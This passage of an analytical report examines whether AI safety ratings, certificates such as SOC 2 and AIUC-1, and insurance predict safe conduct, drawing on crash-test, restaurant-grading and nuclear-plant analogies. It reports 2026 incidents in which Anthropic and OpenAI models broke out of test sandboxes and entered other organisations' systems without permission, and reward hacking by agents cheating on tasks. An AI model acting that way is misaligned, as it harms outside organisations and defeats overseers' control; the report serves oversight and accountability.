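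Accounting firms in the institute's programme have their work reviewed by another firm. The institute's most useful step was to tell these reviewers, in May 2026, that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that where the risk seems high, a reviewer may compare about five files from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards. The guidance doesn't name Delve, but it fits the alleged pattern well, because a copied report can look normal until someone compares it with another.

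These reviews happen only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Pearlman, who works for a company that assesses suppliers, notes that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A firm producing 20 reports a month could issue 360 in that time. AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria in October 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Better criteria would help honest auditors but can't stop anyone from copying a conclusion.

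In DeepDelver's account, one writer says that Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 when the client threatened to go elsewhere, and offered to add an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Many large customers accepted the client's SOC 2 report without opening it. Others asked for the results of the penetration test, which the client had never had, and the client lost several deals. These are one anonymous client's recollections, but they suggest that a buyer without special expertise can expose a hollow report by asking for the underlying evidence.

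Reading only the report would help less. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, written by a law firm, advises buyers to be suspicious when hundreds of organisations all report no incidents. Noticing that pattern requires comparing reports from many companies, which the peer reviewers may now do but confidentiality usually prevents buyers from doing.

### Fake products that earned the ENERGY STAR label

The clearest evidence that a faked application can succeed comes from the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. In 2009 and early 2010, its staff invented four companies and applied for the ENERGY STAR label for 20 nonexistent products. *Covert Testing Shows the Energy Star Program Certification Process Is Vulnerable to Fraud and Abuse* (2010) describes the test.

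The programme approved 15 of the 20 products, rejected two and did not respond on the other three. The approved products included an alarm clock that ran on petrol and an "air cleaner" whose photograph showed an electric heater with a feather duster attached. Real businesses contacted two of the fake companies about buying their products because the programme publicly listed them as partners.

This means that about three-quarters of applications like these would succeed, not that three-quarters of labelled products were fake. The number of fakes on sale depended on how many companies tried. The investigators tested only the application process. Officials replied that they tested some products already in shops and that competitors reported cheats, but the study did not assess how well that worked. The refrigerator makers Houde studied redesigned their products to meet each new limit, so they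 evidently took the requirement seriously even while the programme relied on manufacturers' own claims. Rivals can easily measure electricity use, which probably kept many manufacturers honest.

Soon afterwards, the government made the label harder to get. From 2011, a manufacturer could use it only after an approved laboratory had tested the product and an independent certifier had certified it. Certifiers also had to retest a share of products each year. Retesting deters fraud only if manufacturers lose the label when their products fail, but that threat then lasts for as long as the product is on sale.

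The overseer of an AI scheme could run the same covert test at little expense by inventing a small company with an AI agent, writing policies for controls that don't exist, and applying to several certifiers. With 20 such applications, the overseer could at least distinguish a certifier that catches most fabrications from one that catches almost none.

### How far the lesson reaches large AI developers

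The largest developers are unlikely to repeat TRUSTe's pattern exactly. In the example, well-known developers stay away because a badge earns them little, but a real developer may need a certificate to win a single contract worth millions. AWS, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a lack of reputation can't be the main reason companies seek certification.

Weak developers benefit from a badge that hides their weaknesses, but they may avoid a demanding public assessment that could expose them. The companies that ignored the AI Safety Index's questionnaire received low scores, which suggests this kind of avoidance.

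Large developers also get far more scrutiny than a typical seal holder. Journalists, researchers and officials constantly test their products, and false claims can bring legal trouble. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) describes lawsuits that the two states announced on 23 November against SpaceX and the companies behind the Grok chatbot. The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards were effective while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. No court has ruled on these allegations, but developers that make public safety claims must now expect officials to compare those claims with what their products do.

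That comparison is possible because anyone could see the images. Outsiders can't see a developer's internal safeguards, and an auditor may depend on records written by the company, as SOC 2 auditors do. Fabrication would be riskier for a large developer than for a start-up, since more employees could expose the fraud and the company has more to lose. But public attention does little to verify a large developer's internal controls.

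The lesson applies most directly to the many small companies that build AI agents on large developers' models. Few buyers know these companies, hardly anyone tests their products independently, and a badge can win them their first big customer. A large developer may also buy from such companies and give them access to its systems. If it accepts a supplier's badge without reading the report behind it, a faked report can weaken the developer's own security, even if outsiders watch the developer closely.

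## Whether a high rating predicts safer conduct

A rating can be honest, independent and hard to fake but still be a poor guide to what a developer will do next. Predictive validity is the statistical term for how well a score forecasts a later outcome. A school entrance exam has predictive validity if applicants with higher marks later do better at the school, and a safety rating has it if developers with higher ratings later cause less harm.

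### What a fair test needs

To test whether ratings predict conduct, the rater has to set them before anyone knows the outcomes. The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index added an indicator on major safety incidents, which covers publicly reported harms and how each company responded. It is sensible for a rating to count these, but if a company gets a lower grade in summer because of a bad incident in spring, the match between the two is no evidence that the grade can predict conduct.

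The developers also need comparable exposure, meaning similar opportunities for something to go wrong. Suppose a careful developer runs 100,000 risky tests a year and one in 50,000 goes wrong, while a careless developer runs 5,000 and one in 10,000 goes wrong. Each of the careful developer's tests is one-fifth as likely to go wrong, but it can expect two incidents a year, compared with 0.5 for the careless developer.

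Unequal reporting makes the comparison worse. If the careful developer finds and publishes every incident and the careless one finds only half of its own, the public record will show, on average, eight times as many incidents at the careful developer. For a fair test, outsiders would need to count incidents the same way at every company.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the top four places, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Within two months of that date, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Reports that summer also described unauthorised actions by Google DeepMind's and Meta's models, but the evidence is strongest for Anthropic and OpenAI, which published detailed accounts.

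OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledges that the models took dangerous actions that no human had directed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

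These incidents are an imperfect test of the Index because some of the conduct came before the institute's cut-off. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April. At OpenAI, the first signs appeared in May, and an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access late that month. The institute could hardly have known about this conduct, even from its questionnaire, because Anthropic itself didn't find its incidents until 24 July, and the OpenAI leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

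### Whether the Index missed what mattered

A critic could argue that the Index measured the wrong things. None of its 37 indicators covers how securely a developer seals off its test environments. The closest is an indicator on monitoring and controlling models during internal use, one of four in the existential safety domain. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ in that domain, but they got a B+ and a B-, respectively, for information sharing. The overall grade averages the domains, so the information sharing grades partly offset the low grades in the domain closest to what went wrong.

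The Index's written advice was more useful than its grades. It recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company, and that Anthropic treat prevention as seriously as detection. Someone who read this advice would have been less surprised by what happened in July than someone who saw only that the two companies came first and second.

In the Index's defence, a C+ does not certify that a company is safe, and the top-ranked companies may have had more opportunities for an incident and been more willing to admit one. OpenAI attributes most of the activity at Hugging Face to a highly capable, unreleased research model. A company without such a model could not have had the same incident. But capability explains less of Anthropic's record, because Anthropic writes that its models used only basic techniques. Other developers' models could presumably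 have done the same if someone had left the connection open.

Disclosure probably matters more. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. If Anthropic had never looked, its public record would still be clean. DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the absence of a known incident at either company is weak evidence that none happened.

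This defence goes too far if incidents at highly rated companies count as evidence of honesty and a lack of incidents counts as evidence of safety, because no result could then count against the rating. Defenders should name something that better developers ought to do better, such as noticing quickly when a test goes wrong. The top two companies did badly on that measure. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. More capable models and franker reporting don't explain these delays.

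Outside investigation of the incidents has also been limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's account of May and June, when action might have prevented the intrusion.

### Why nine companies cannot settle the question

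If four of the nine companies had incidents and the ranking were unrelated to which ones, the chance that they would be the top four is 1 in 126. Even if one counts only Anthropic and OpenAI, the chance that they would be the top two is 1 in 36. The pattern is therefore probably not a coincidence. But the companies with the highest grades also have strong models, large testing programmes and a habit of answering questions, and with only nine companies, no statistical method can separate the effects of these characteristics.

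Even if every company had equal exposure and reported everything, luck would still affect which group had fewer incidents. Suppose the Index works well, and each of the top four companies has a 25% chance of a serious incident in a given year, while each of the other five has a 50% chance. The top group would have the lower incident rate in only about 76% of years. If the Index were useless and all nine companies had a 50% chance, the top group would still have the lower rate in about 50% of years. A single year in which the top group did better would therefore be only about one and a half times as likely if the Index worked well as if it were useless.

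Counting test runs instead of companies would provide more data. Anthropic had one incident for every 47,002 runs it reviewed. A developer with the same rate that reviewed only 5,000 runs would have about a 10% chance of finding any incident, so finding none would be little evidence that it was safer. Runs are not fully independent, since one fault can affect many of them, and four of Anthropic's six affected runs came from the same test. Even so, comparing incident rates per run is fairer than comparing developers by whether their incidents made the news.

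### Compliance with the White House commitments

Incidents are rare, so researchers have also checked whether developers keep their promises. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights. Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

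| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2.28 (C) |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2.66 (C+) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 76.7% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 66.7% | 1.32 (D+) |
| Average of all 16 signatories | 53.3% | |

The two assessments broadly agree, except on which company comes first. OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single indicator in the White House study, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, so that lead is too small to interpret. The broader agreement means less than it seems to, because both assessments rely heavily on what companies publish, and a company that documents its work well will tend to do well in both, whatever its conduct.

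Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are far from a measure of conduct. They credited companies for steps in the right direction even when other behaviour contradicted those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they made no models that produce them. The researchers also could not tell whether a company changed its behaviour after signing or would have done the same anyway.

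The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (One passage in the study gives an average of 22.9%, but that is higher than its individual company scores allow.) A zero means the company did not publish sufficient evidence. Some may have kept quiet because describing their defences would help a thief, though the other five published enough to score above zero.

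OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to get credit on one indicator, for testing their models against every type of risk named in the commitments, including cyber capabilities. In 2026, both companies' models escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. The testing that earned them a point therefore also increased their risk of incidents. They needed better containment for the tests they ran rather than less testing.

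### The weakened pledges to pause

A promise is most useful as a guide to conduct when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

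The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached danger limits. Some of the four justified the change by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

There is a serious argument for that condition. A developer that stops alone slows its own work but not its rivals', so the companies with the weakest safeguards may take the lead. If the paused developer was also the most careful one, the public could be less safe than before. But the condition makes the pledge nearly worthless in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners, because each developer can justify continuing by pointing to the others.

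The industry's more recent calls for restraint have the same weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, these calls all depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. None of the proposals defines what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

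Later that summer, the companies' conduct was in some ways better than their written pledges. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found signs of trouble, without waiting for a competitor to do the same. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, also records a temporary halt in training. OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models. These pauses were limited and came after outsiders had been affected, whereas the old pledges were meant to prevent harm. Still, they are evidence that a company can be more cautious than its written policy suggests, as well as less.

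### How a policy can keep its score after losing its force

Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ both before and after it dropped the pledge. The later score, from July, was 0.04 short of a B-, so the score had fallen by less than 0.04, if at all. The panel criticised the change but still gave the company a B- for its safety framework, the highest grade any company received in that domain.

Averaging is part of the explanation. Suppose a rater scores a policy on 20 equally weighted promises, and a developer gets 80% on each. One is a promise to stop if safeguards are not ready. The developer then adds an exception for when a rival is close behind, and the rater lowers the score for that promise to 20%. The total falls only from 80% to 77%.

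Yet many of the other 19 promises may depend on the one that changed. A policy might describe careful tests, clear danger limits and a senior official's review of the results, all meant to lead to a pause when a model crossed a limit. Without the pause, the company can follow every other step and still go ahead.

A rater could reflect this by multiplying the average score for the other promises by the score for the promise to stop. This would lower the developer's result from 64% to 16%. That is probably too harsh, since the public can still learn about risks from the tests, and managers can add safeguards in response. A simpler rule would cap the grade of any policy that lets the developer waive its main limit without outside approval.

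The institute praised Anthropic's framework for its detail and its commitments to third-party audits, and the panel could reasonably have weighed these against the lost pledge when it gave the B-. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell how much the loss of the pledge lowered Anthropic's grade. But the institute concluded that the public messaging of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI differed enough from their behaviour to make stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If that is right, a rating that gives credit for stated commitments needs regular checks against behaviour.

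### How researchers checked crash-test stars

Car safety has enough data to check ratings against outcomes. Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, used Swedish police reports from 1994 to 2000 to test whether cars with more Euro NCAP stars protected their drivers better in real crashes.

Lie and Tingvall accounted for exposure by studying collisions between two cars. A simple count of injuries could mislead because a sports car, for example, might crash at higher speeds than a family car. Two cars that hit each other are in the same crash, so the other car provides a standard for comparison. Lie and Tingvall divided the number of crashes that badly injured or killed the rated car's driver by the number that badly injured or killed the other driver. A result below 1 means that the rated car's driver did better.

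| Stars | Both drivers badly hurt | Only the rated car's driver | Only the other driver | Relative risk | Adjusted for weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rated | 343 | 411 | 473 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Two | 55 | 80 | 91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three | 68 | 59 | 140 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Four | 20 | 11 | 28 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

For three-star cars, for example, the calculation is (68 + 59) / (68 + 140), or 0.61. The last column adjusts for weight, because a heavier car protects its own driver but puts the other driver at greater risk. Overall, cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating.

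The stars made no clear difference to minor injuries, and the data included only 59 serious crashes involving four-star cars, too few to distinguish them reliably from three-star ones. Lie and Tingvall also warn that their result doesn't prove that the stars can predict an individual model's safety. Carmakers with high standards generally do well in the tests, but a car designed only to pass them might not do well on the road. That possibility matters less to a buyer, who benefits from the correlation whatever its cause, than to a regulator who hopes to save lives by pushing companies towards higher ratings.

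A larger Swedish study, *Developments in car crash safety*, later examined 202,360 two-car crashes. Five-star cars had a 22% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than two-star cars, and a 40% lower risk of death. Strandroth and colleagues found that cars with better Euro NCAP pedestrian scores caused less severe injuries to pedestrians, according to the literature review in *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers’ Injury Severity*.

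Small samples can give strange results even for car safety ratings. *Side impact motor vehicle crashes* examined 411 cases of adults in the rear seats of cars with side-crash ratings. The rate of serious or fatal injury was 1.9% in cars rated "good", 8.2% in cars rated "acceptable" and 1.6% in cars rated "poor". This evidence is too weak to justify recommending a poorly rated car, and a sample of nine AI companies is far smaller.

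### A common test for AI agents

AI has no equivalent of police crash reports, but outsiders can compare developers by giving all their models the same tests. The security company Gray Swan began publishing such results in December 2026, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Its tracker includes 25 scenarios that measure reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task properly. Reward hacking is relevant here because OpenAI identified agents' attempts to cheat on their tasks as a main cause of the Hugging Face incident.

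OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The results for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI fit the Index's July ranking, in which xAI came seventh, but the result for Google DeepMind, which came third, did not. Another Google DeepMind model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best of all at resisting hidden instructions from attackers, which succeeded only 2.3% of the time, so a single grade for the company can't predict both results.

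The tracker is a fairer test than the summer's incidents because the institute had fixed its grades months earlier and Gray Swan did the measuring. But it covers only how models behave in a test, which is just one part of how a company behaves. OpenAI had also had several months since July to address cheating, so its low rate may partly reflect fixes made after the incident. The institute could test the ratings against real incidents by using its survey to ask every developer how many risky test runs it had reviewed and how many had gone wrong, both of which Anthropic has already published.

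## What buyers and insurers do with certificates

If a certificate helps developers win contracts or get cheaper insurance, they have a reason to improve their safeguards, but also a reason to seek the certificate without improving them.

### When the reward pays for real improvement

Suppose real safeguards would cost a developer $150,000 and give it a 90% chance of passing. Tidying its documents and rehearsing for the test would cost $20,000 and give it a 40% chance. The table shows what the developer would earn from each choice, on average, after costs.

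| Value of the certificate | Chance that rehearsal alone passes | Gain from rehearsal | Gain from real safeguards | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 40% | −$4,000 | −$114,000 | Neither |
| $200,000 | 40% | $60,000 | $30,000 | Rehearse |
| $400,000 | 40% | $140,000 | $210,000 | Improve |
| $200,000 | 10% | $0 | $30,000 | Improve |

A moderate reward leads the developer to rehearse for the test rather than improve. The developer will improve if the reward is large, or if the reward stays moderate but the test is harder to rehearse for.

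If real safeguards are worth more to a developer than they cost, it will choose them over rehearsing for the assessment when their extra cost is less than the certificate's value multiplied by the difference in pass rates. For example, if the certificate is worth $200,000 and the pass rate is 50 percentage points higher with real safeguards, the developer will spend up to $100,000 more on them than on rehearsal. If the pass rates were the same, it would have no reason to pay more for real safeguards, however valuable the certificate was.

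Safeguards also have some value without a certificate, because they prevent losses to the developer. If they saved the developer $50,000, their net cost would fall to $100,000, and it would choose them even in the case shown in the second row. But harm to strangers may cost the developer nothing, so certifiers need the hardest tests for safeguards that prevent it.

### AIUC-1 and its holders

AIUC-1 is harder to rehearse for because testers attack the agent as well as read its documents. The standard has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. In VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents*, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says, for example, that testers try thousands of times to make a customer-service agent say something racist, pay an undeserved refund or leak another customer's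 data.

Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that the test library contains over 5,000 scenarios. Many are variations on the same attack, so the count is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses the tests would find. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which makes rehearsing for an old test less useful. In January 2026 it added a large set of controls for voice agents.

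In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society areas, where the auditor must use more judgement. He advises buyers to check what testing was done there. Buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

Schellman became the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1 in February 2026. Sensiba lists Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as other accredited auditors. Sensiba will get full accreditation once it completes an audit under observation.

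Companies that have announced certificates include:

- ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents and was the first holder
- Intercom, which sells customer-service agents
- UiPath, which sells software for automating office work

Cisco and JPMorgan Chase helped to develop the standard, which does not make them holders.

None of the three certificate holders is a leading developer of general-purpose models. If an agent runs on another company's model, the agent's certificate is not evidence of how that company trains, secures or releases the model.

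A certificate may cover less than a buyer expects. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides which product to submit and which tools and data connections to include. A bank might buy an agent that can move money after seeing a certificate for a version that could only answer questions.

### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. In its announcement, Schellman (2026) confirms that AIUC does the technical evaluation and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects evidence and writes the report.

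The security researcher Zack Korman argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. A stricter standard would mean fewer certificates issued and fewer insurance policies sold. An auditor that finds too many faults could annoy both the client that chose it and the company that accredits it. Zeltser compares the arrangement to the issuer-pays model in credit ratings.

AIUC's founders reply that if they certified unsafe agents, AIUC would bear the losses. Kvist has also argued more generally that insurers have an incentive to tell the truth, because an insurer that overstates a risk loses customers to a cheaper rival, and one that understates it has to pay the claims.

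This is a good argument about whoever pays the claims, but that doesn't seem to be AIUC. Kvist told VentureBeat that the policies would be "backed by the balance sheets of the big insurers". Mindgard reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer and instead designs, prices and sells policies for one, earning a commission and possibly a bonus when claims are low. It names Beazley, a large insurer, as a partner. Mindgard relies on unnamed media reports, so the details are uncertain, but its account fits what Kvist said. Armilla, a rival that also sells AI policies on behalf of insurers, names Chaucer as the underwriter for its product.

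An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose AIUC is deciding whether to certify a weak agent. The agent's maker would pay a premium of $200,000, and expected claims are $300,000. AIUC gets 15% of the premium and a bonus of 10% of the insurer's profit on all its AIUC policies.

| | AIUC | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $0 | $200,000 |
| Commission | $30,000 | −$30,000 |
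| Expected claims | $0 | −$300,000 |
| Change in AIUC's bonus | −$13,000 | $13,000 |
| Total | $17,000 | −$117,000 |

AIUC would gain from certifying a weak agent that the insurer should refuse to cover. If AIUC gave up the bonus and took a quarter of the insurer's profit or loss, it would lose $2,500 on that agent and have a reason to reject it.

Under the original terms, an insurer that kept losing money could still end its partnership with AIUC. The same kind of reputational check often failed to restrain credit rating agencies. But the insurer is better placed than an investor who trusted a rating, because it sees every claim, has its own money at stake and can demand the test results. The founders' reply therefore depends on how well the insurer supervises AIUC, and buyers should ask which insurer bears the risk and whether AIUC shares any of it.

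Even insurers that bear losses don't always demand better safety. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes a 2025 study of cyber insurance by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff. They concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while keeping their security requirements shallow and enforcing them inconsistently. An insurer can make money on a poorly protected customer by charging more, without making that customer safer.

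### What a certificate does for a buyer

Buyers rarely publish their purchasing rules, so most public claims about demand for AIUC-1 come from companies with something to sell. Kvist says that AIUC's independent tests helped Ada, which makes customer-service agents, win a contract with a top-five social media company. The contract may well have depended on the tests, but the buyer hasn't given its own account, and Kvist credits the test results, not a certificate. Zeltser's advice to agent makers suggests that demand isn't yet universal. He writes that the clearest reason to get certified would be that buyers ask for it, but he also gives reasons to do it if they don't.

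The insurance may matter more to a buyer than the certificate. According to CSIS, business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers that can't prove they have the right cover. ElevenLabs uses insurance as a selling point, telling customers that they can now insure against risks such as an agent giving incorrect information.

Insurance is attractive because the model's developer usually accepts little liability. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If an agent maker pays OpenAI $30,000 a year and a fault in the model costs one of the agent maker's customers $2 million, the agent maker could recover at most $30,000 from OpenAI. OpenAI and several other developers do protect customers against copyright and similar claims, but that protection wouldn't cover most other losses.

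CSIS reports that AIUC insures each company for up to $50 million. If that were the limit for all claims in a year and a faulty agent cost 1,000 customers $1 million each, the policy would cover 5% of their losses. A buyer needs to know whether the limit applies to each customer or is shared by all of them.

A buyer also needs to know what happens if an agent fails a quarterly test. Mindgard found no public rules on how long a company has to fix the fault before it loses its certificate. A buyer could use the contract to require the supplier to report a failed test within a few days, whatever AIUC decides.

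### Insurers' exclusions of AI risks

Certified agents are entering a market where many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. Older business policies often neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in such policies, according to an AIUC report summarised in Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC benefits commercially from this finding because it sells the alternative to silent cover, although the report's co-authors include people from insurers, brokers and universities.

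A standard clause that took effect in January 2026 lets American insurers explicitly exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The clause was written by the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording and is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. In July, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

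Some insurance exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would rule out claims about certified and untested agents alike. A certificate might help an agent's maker buy a separate policy, but it would not restore the cover that the maker's customer had lost.

Insurers don't necessarily use every exclusion they get approved. AIG, for instance, obtained permission for one but said it had no current plans to apply it. Insurers can also reduce cover in less visible ways. Life Insurance International, citing the Financial Times, reports that QBE has set lower payment limits for cases in which criminals break into a company's AI system to use it without paying. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow the definitions in a policy instead of adding an obvious AI exclusion.

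Insurers advise customers to read policy wording closely. Chubb writes in a guide for risk managers that policies vary considerably in how they treat AI losses and that one incident may fall under several policies. Its list of questions for brokers includes whether an exclusion applies when AI was only part of the cause. A company that buys a certified agent should get answers to these questions before relying on the certificate to reduce its risk.

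Some insurers offer explicit AI cover but use their own checks. Munich Re agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the AI performs worse. Beazley's underwriters ask set questions about how a company governs its AI. AIUC ties its insurance more directly to certification. According to Insurance Journal, the company says audit results determine the cost and availability of its insurance. AIUC's announcement gave no figures for the discount, so a developer can't tell from it whether the savings would cover the cost of better safeguards.

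### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter-grade card to display after each hygiene inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that after the change, inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

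The hospital figures were important because inspectors had no control over them. Inspection scores could have risen simply because inspectors were giving restaurants the benefit of the doubt. Jin and Leslie did see signs of this, as many scores were just above the 90 points needed for an A.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader later cast doubt on the health benefit in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and separate records of reported diseases. They found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness there was likely to fall afterwards anyway. The cards may still have made kitchens cleaner, but the fall in hospital admissions is no longer good evidence that they did.

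Several features of the scheme should favour real improvement. Restaurants couldn't choose their inspector or refuse an inspection. Many improvements, such as cleaning more often or keeping food colder, were cheap. Diners saw the grade before they ordered, and they had a strong reason to use it because they were the ones who would get sick.

AI agents meet some of these conditions. A buyer can see a badge before signing a contract and may suffer if the agent leaks the buyer's data. But the agent's maker applies for certification voluntarily and chooses which product to submit and who audits it, and some safeguards are expensive. AI also lacks outcome data like the hospital records, and researchers drew wrong conclusions even from those for years.

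### Confidential ratings of American nuclear plants

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, rate each plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, but chief executives learn how their peers have done. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own, considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

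Joseph Rees describes the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. They also shared financial losses, which gave well-run companies another reason to care about badly run ones. Their joint insurer paid for damage to members' plants, and federal law required all operators to contribute if an accident's harm to the public cost more than the plant's own liability insurance covered.

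Confidentiality made it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but it also meant peer pressure could fail without outsiders noticing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. The threat of a government shutdown seems to have given INPO much of its power. Because a closed reactor earns nothing, that threat was probably a bigger incentive than the insurance discount.

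It is hard to measure how much INPO itself improved safety. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer after it began work, but every American operator belonged to INPO, so researchers had no comparable plants outside it. Government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, which may explain part of the decline.

### Whether AI has the data and the shared exposure

Insurers have little data on AI losses, and the losses they know about vary enormously. CSIS lists one case in which an airline's chatbot cost it 812 Canadian dollars and another in which Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The Lloyd's Market Association acknowledged that insurers' answers to its 2025 survey were mostly based on opinion rather than data. Insurers can't calculate a fair discount for a safeguard without knowing how much it reduces losses.

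INPO also had few nuclear disasters to learn from, so it relied on smaller events, such as unplanned shutdowns and equipment failures, which were common enough to count. AI developers could track smaller incidents in a similar way. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. An insurer can't use that figure to estimate how much an accident would cost, but repeated tests could show whether a developer was improving. CSIS recommends a national incident database modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system.

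Even with better data, insurers could face claims from many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 certified agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. If the agents fail independently, the insurer can expect about $10 million in claims and has less than a 1% chance of paying more than $20 million. If they all run on the same model and fail together, expected claims are still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Certifying each agent separately won't remove this risk if the fault is in the model.

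A disaster at one AI developer could bring tougher rules for all of them, but developers share little financial risk. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captive insurers. A captive is a subsidiary that a company sets up to insure itself, so it gives a developer no stake in its rivals' safety.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC report on insurance for agents, suggests an insurer owned jointly by the leading developers. If five developers shared losses equally and one caused $5 billion of insured damage, each would owe $1 billion. Each would therefore want to inspect the others before joining and to charge risky members more.

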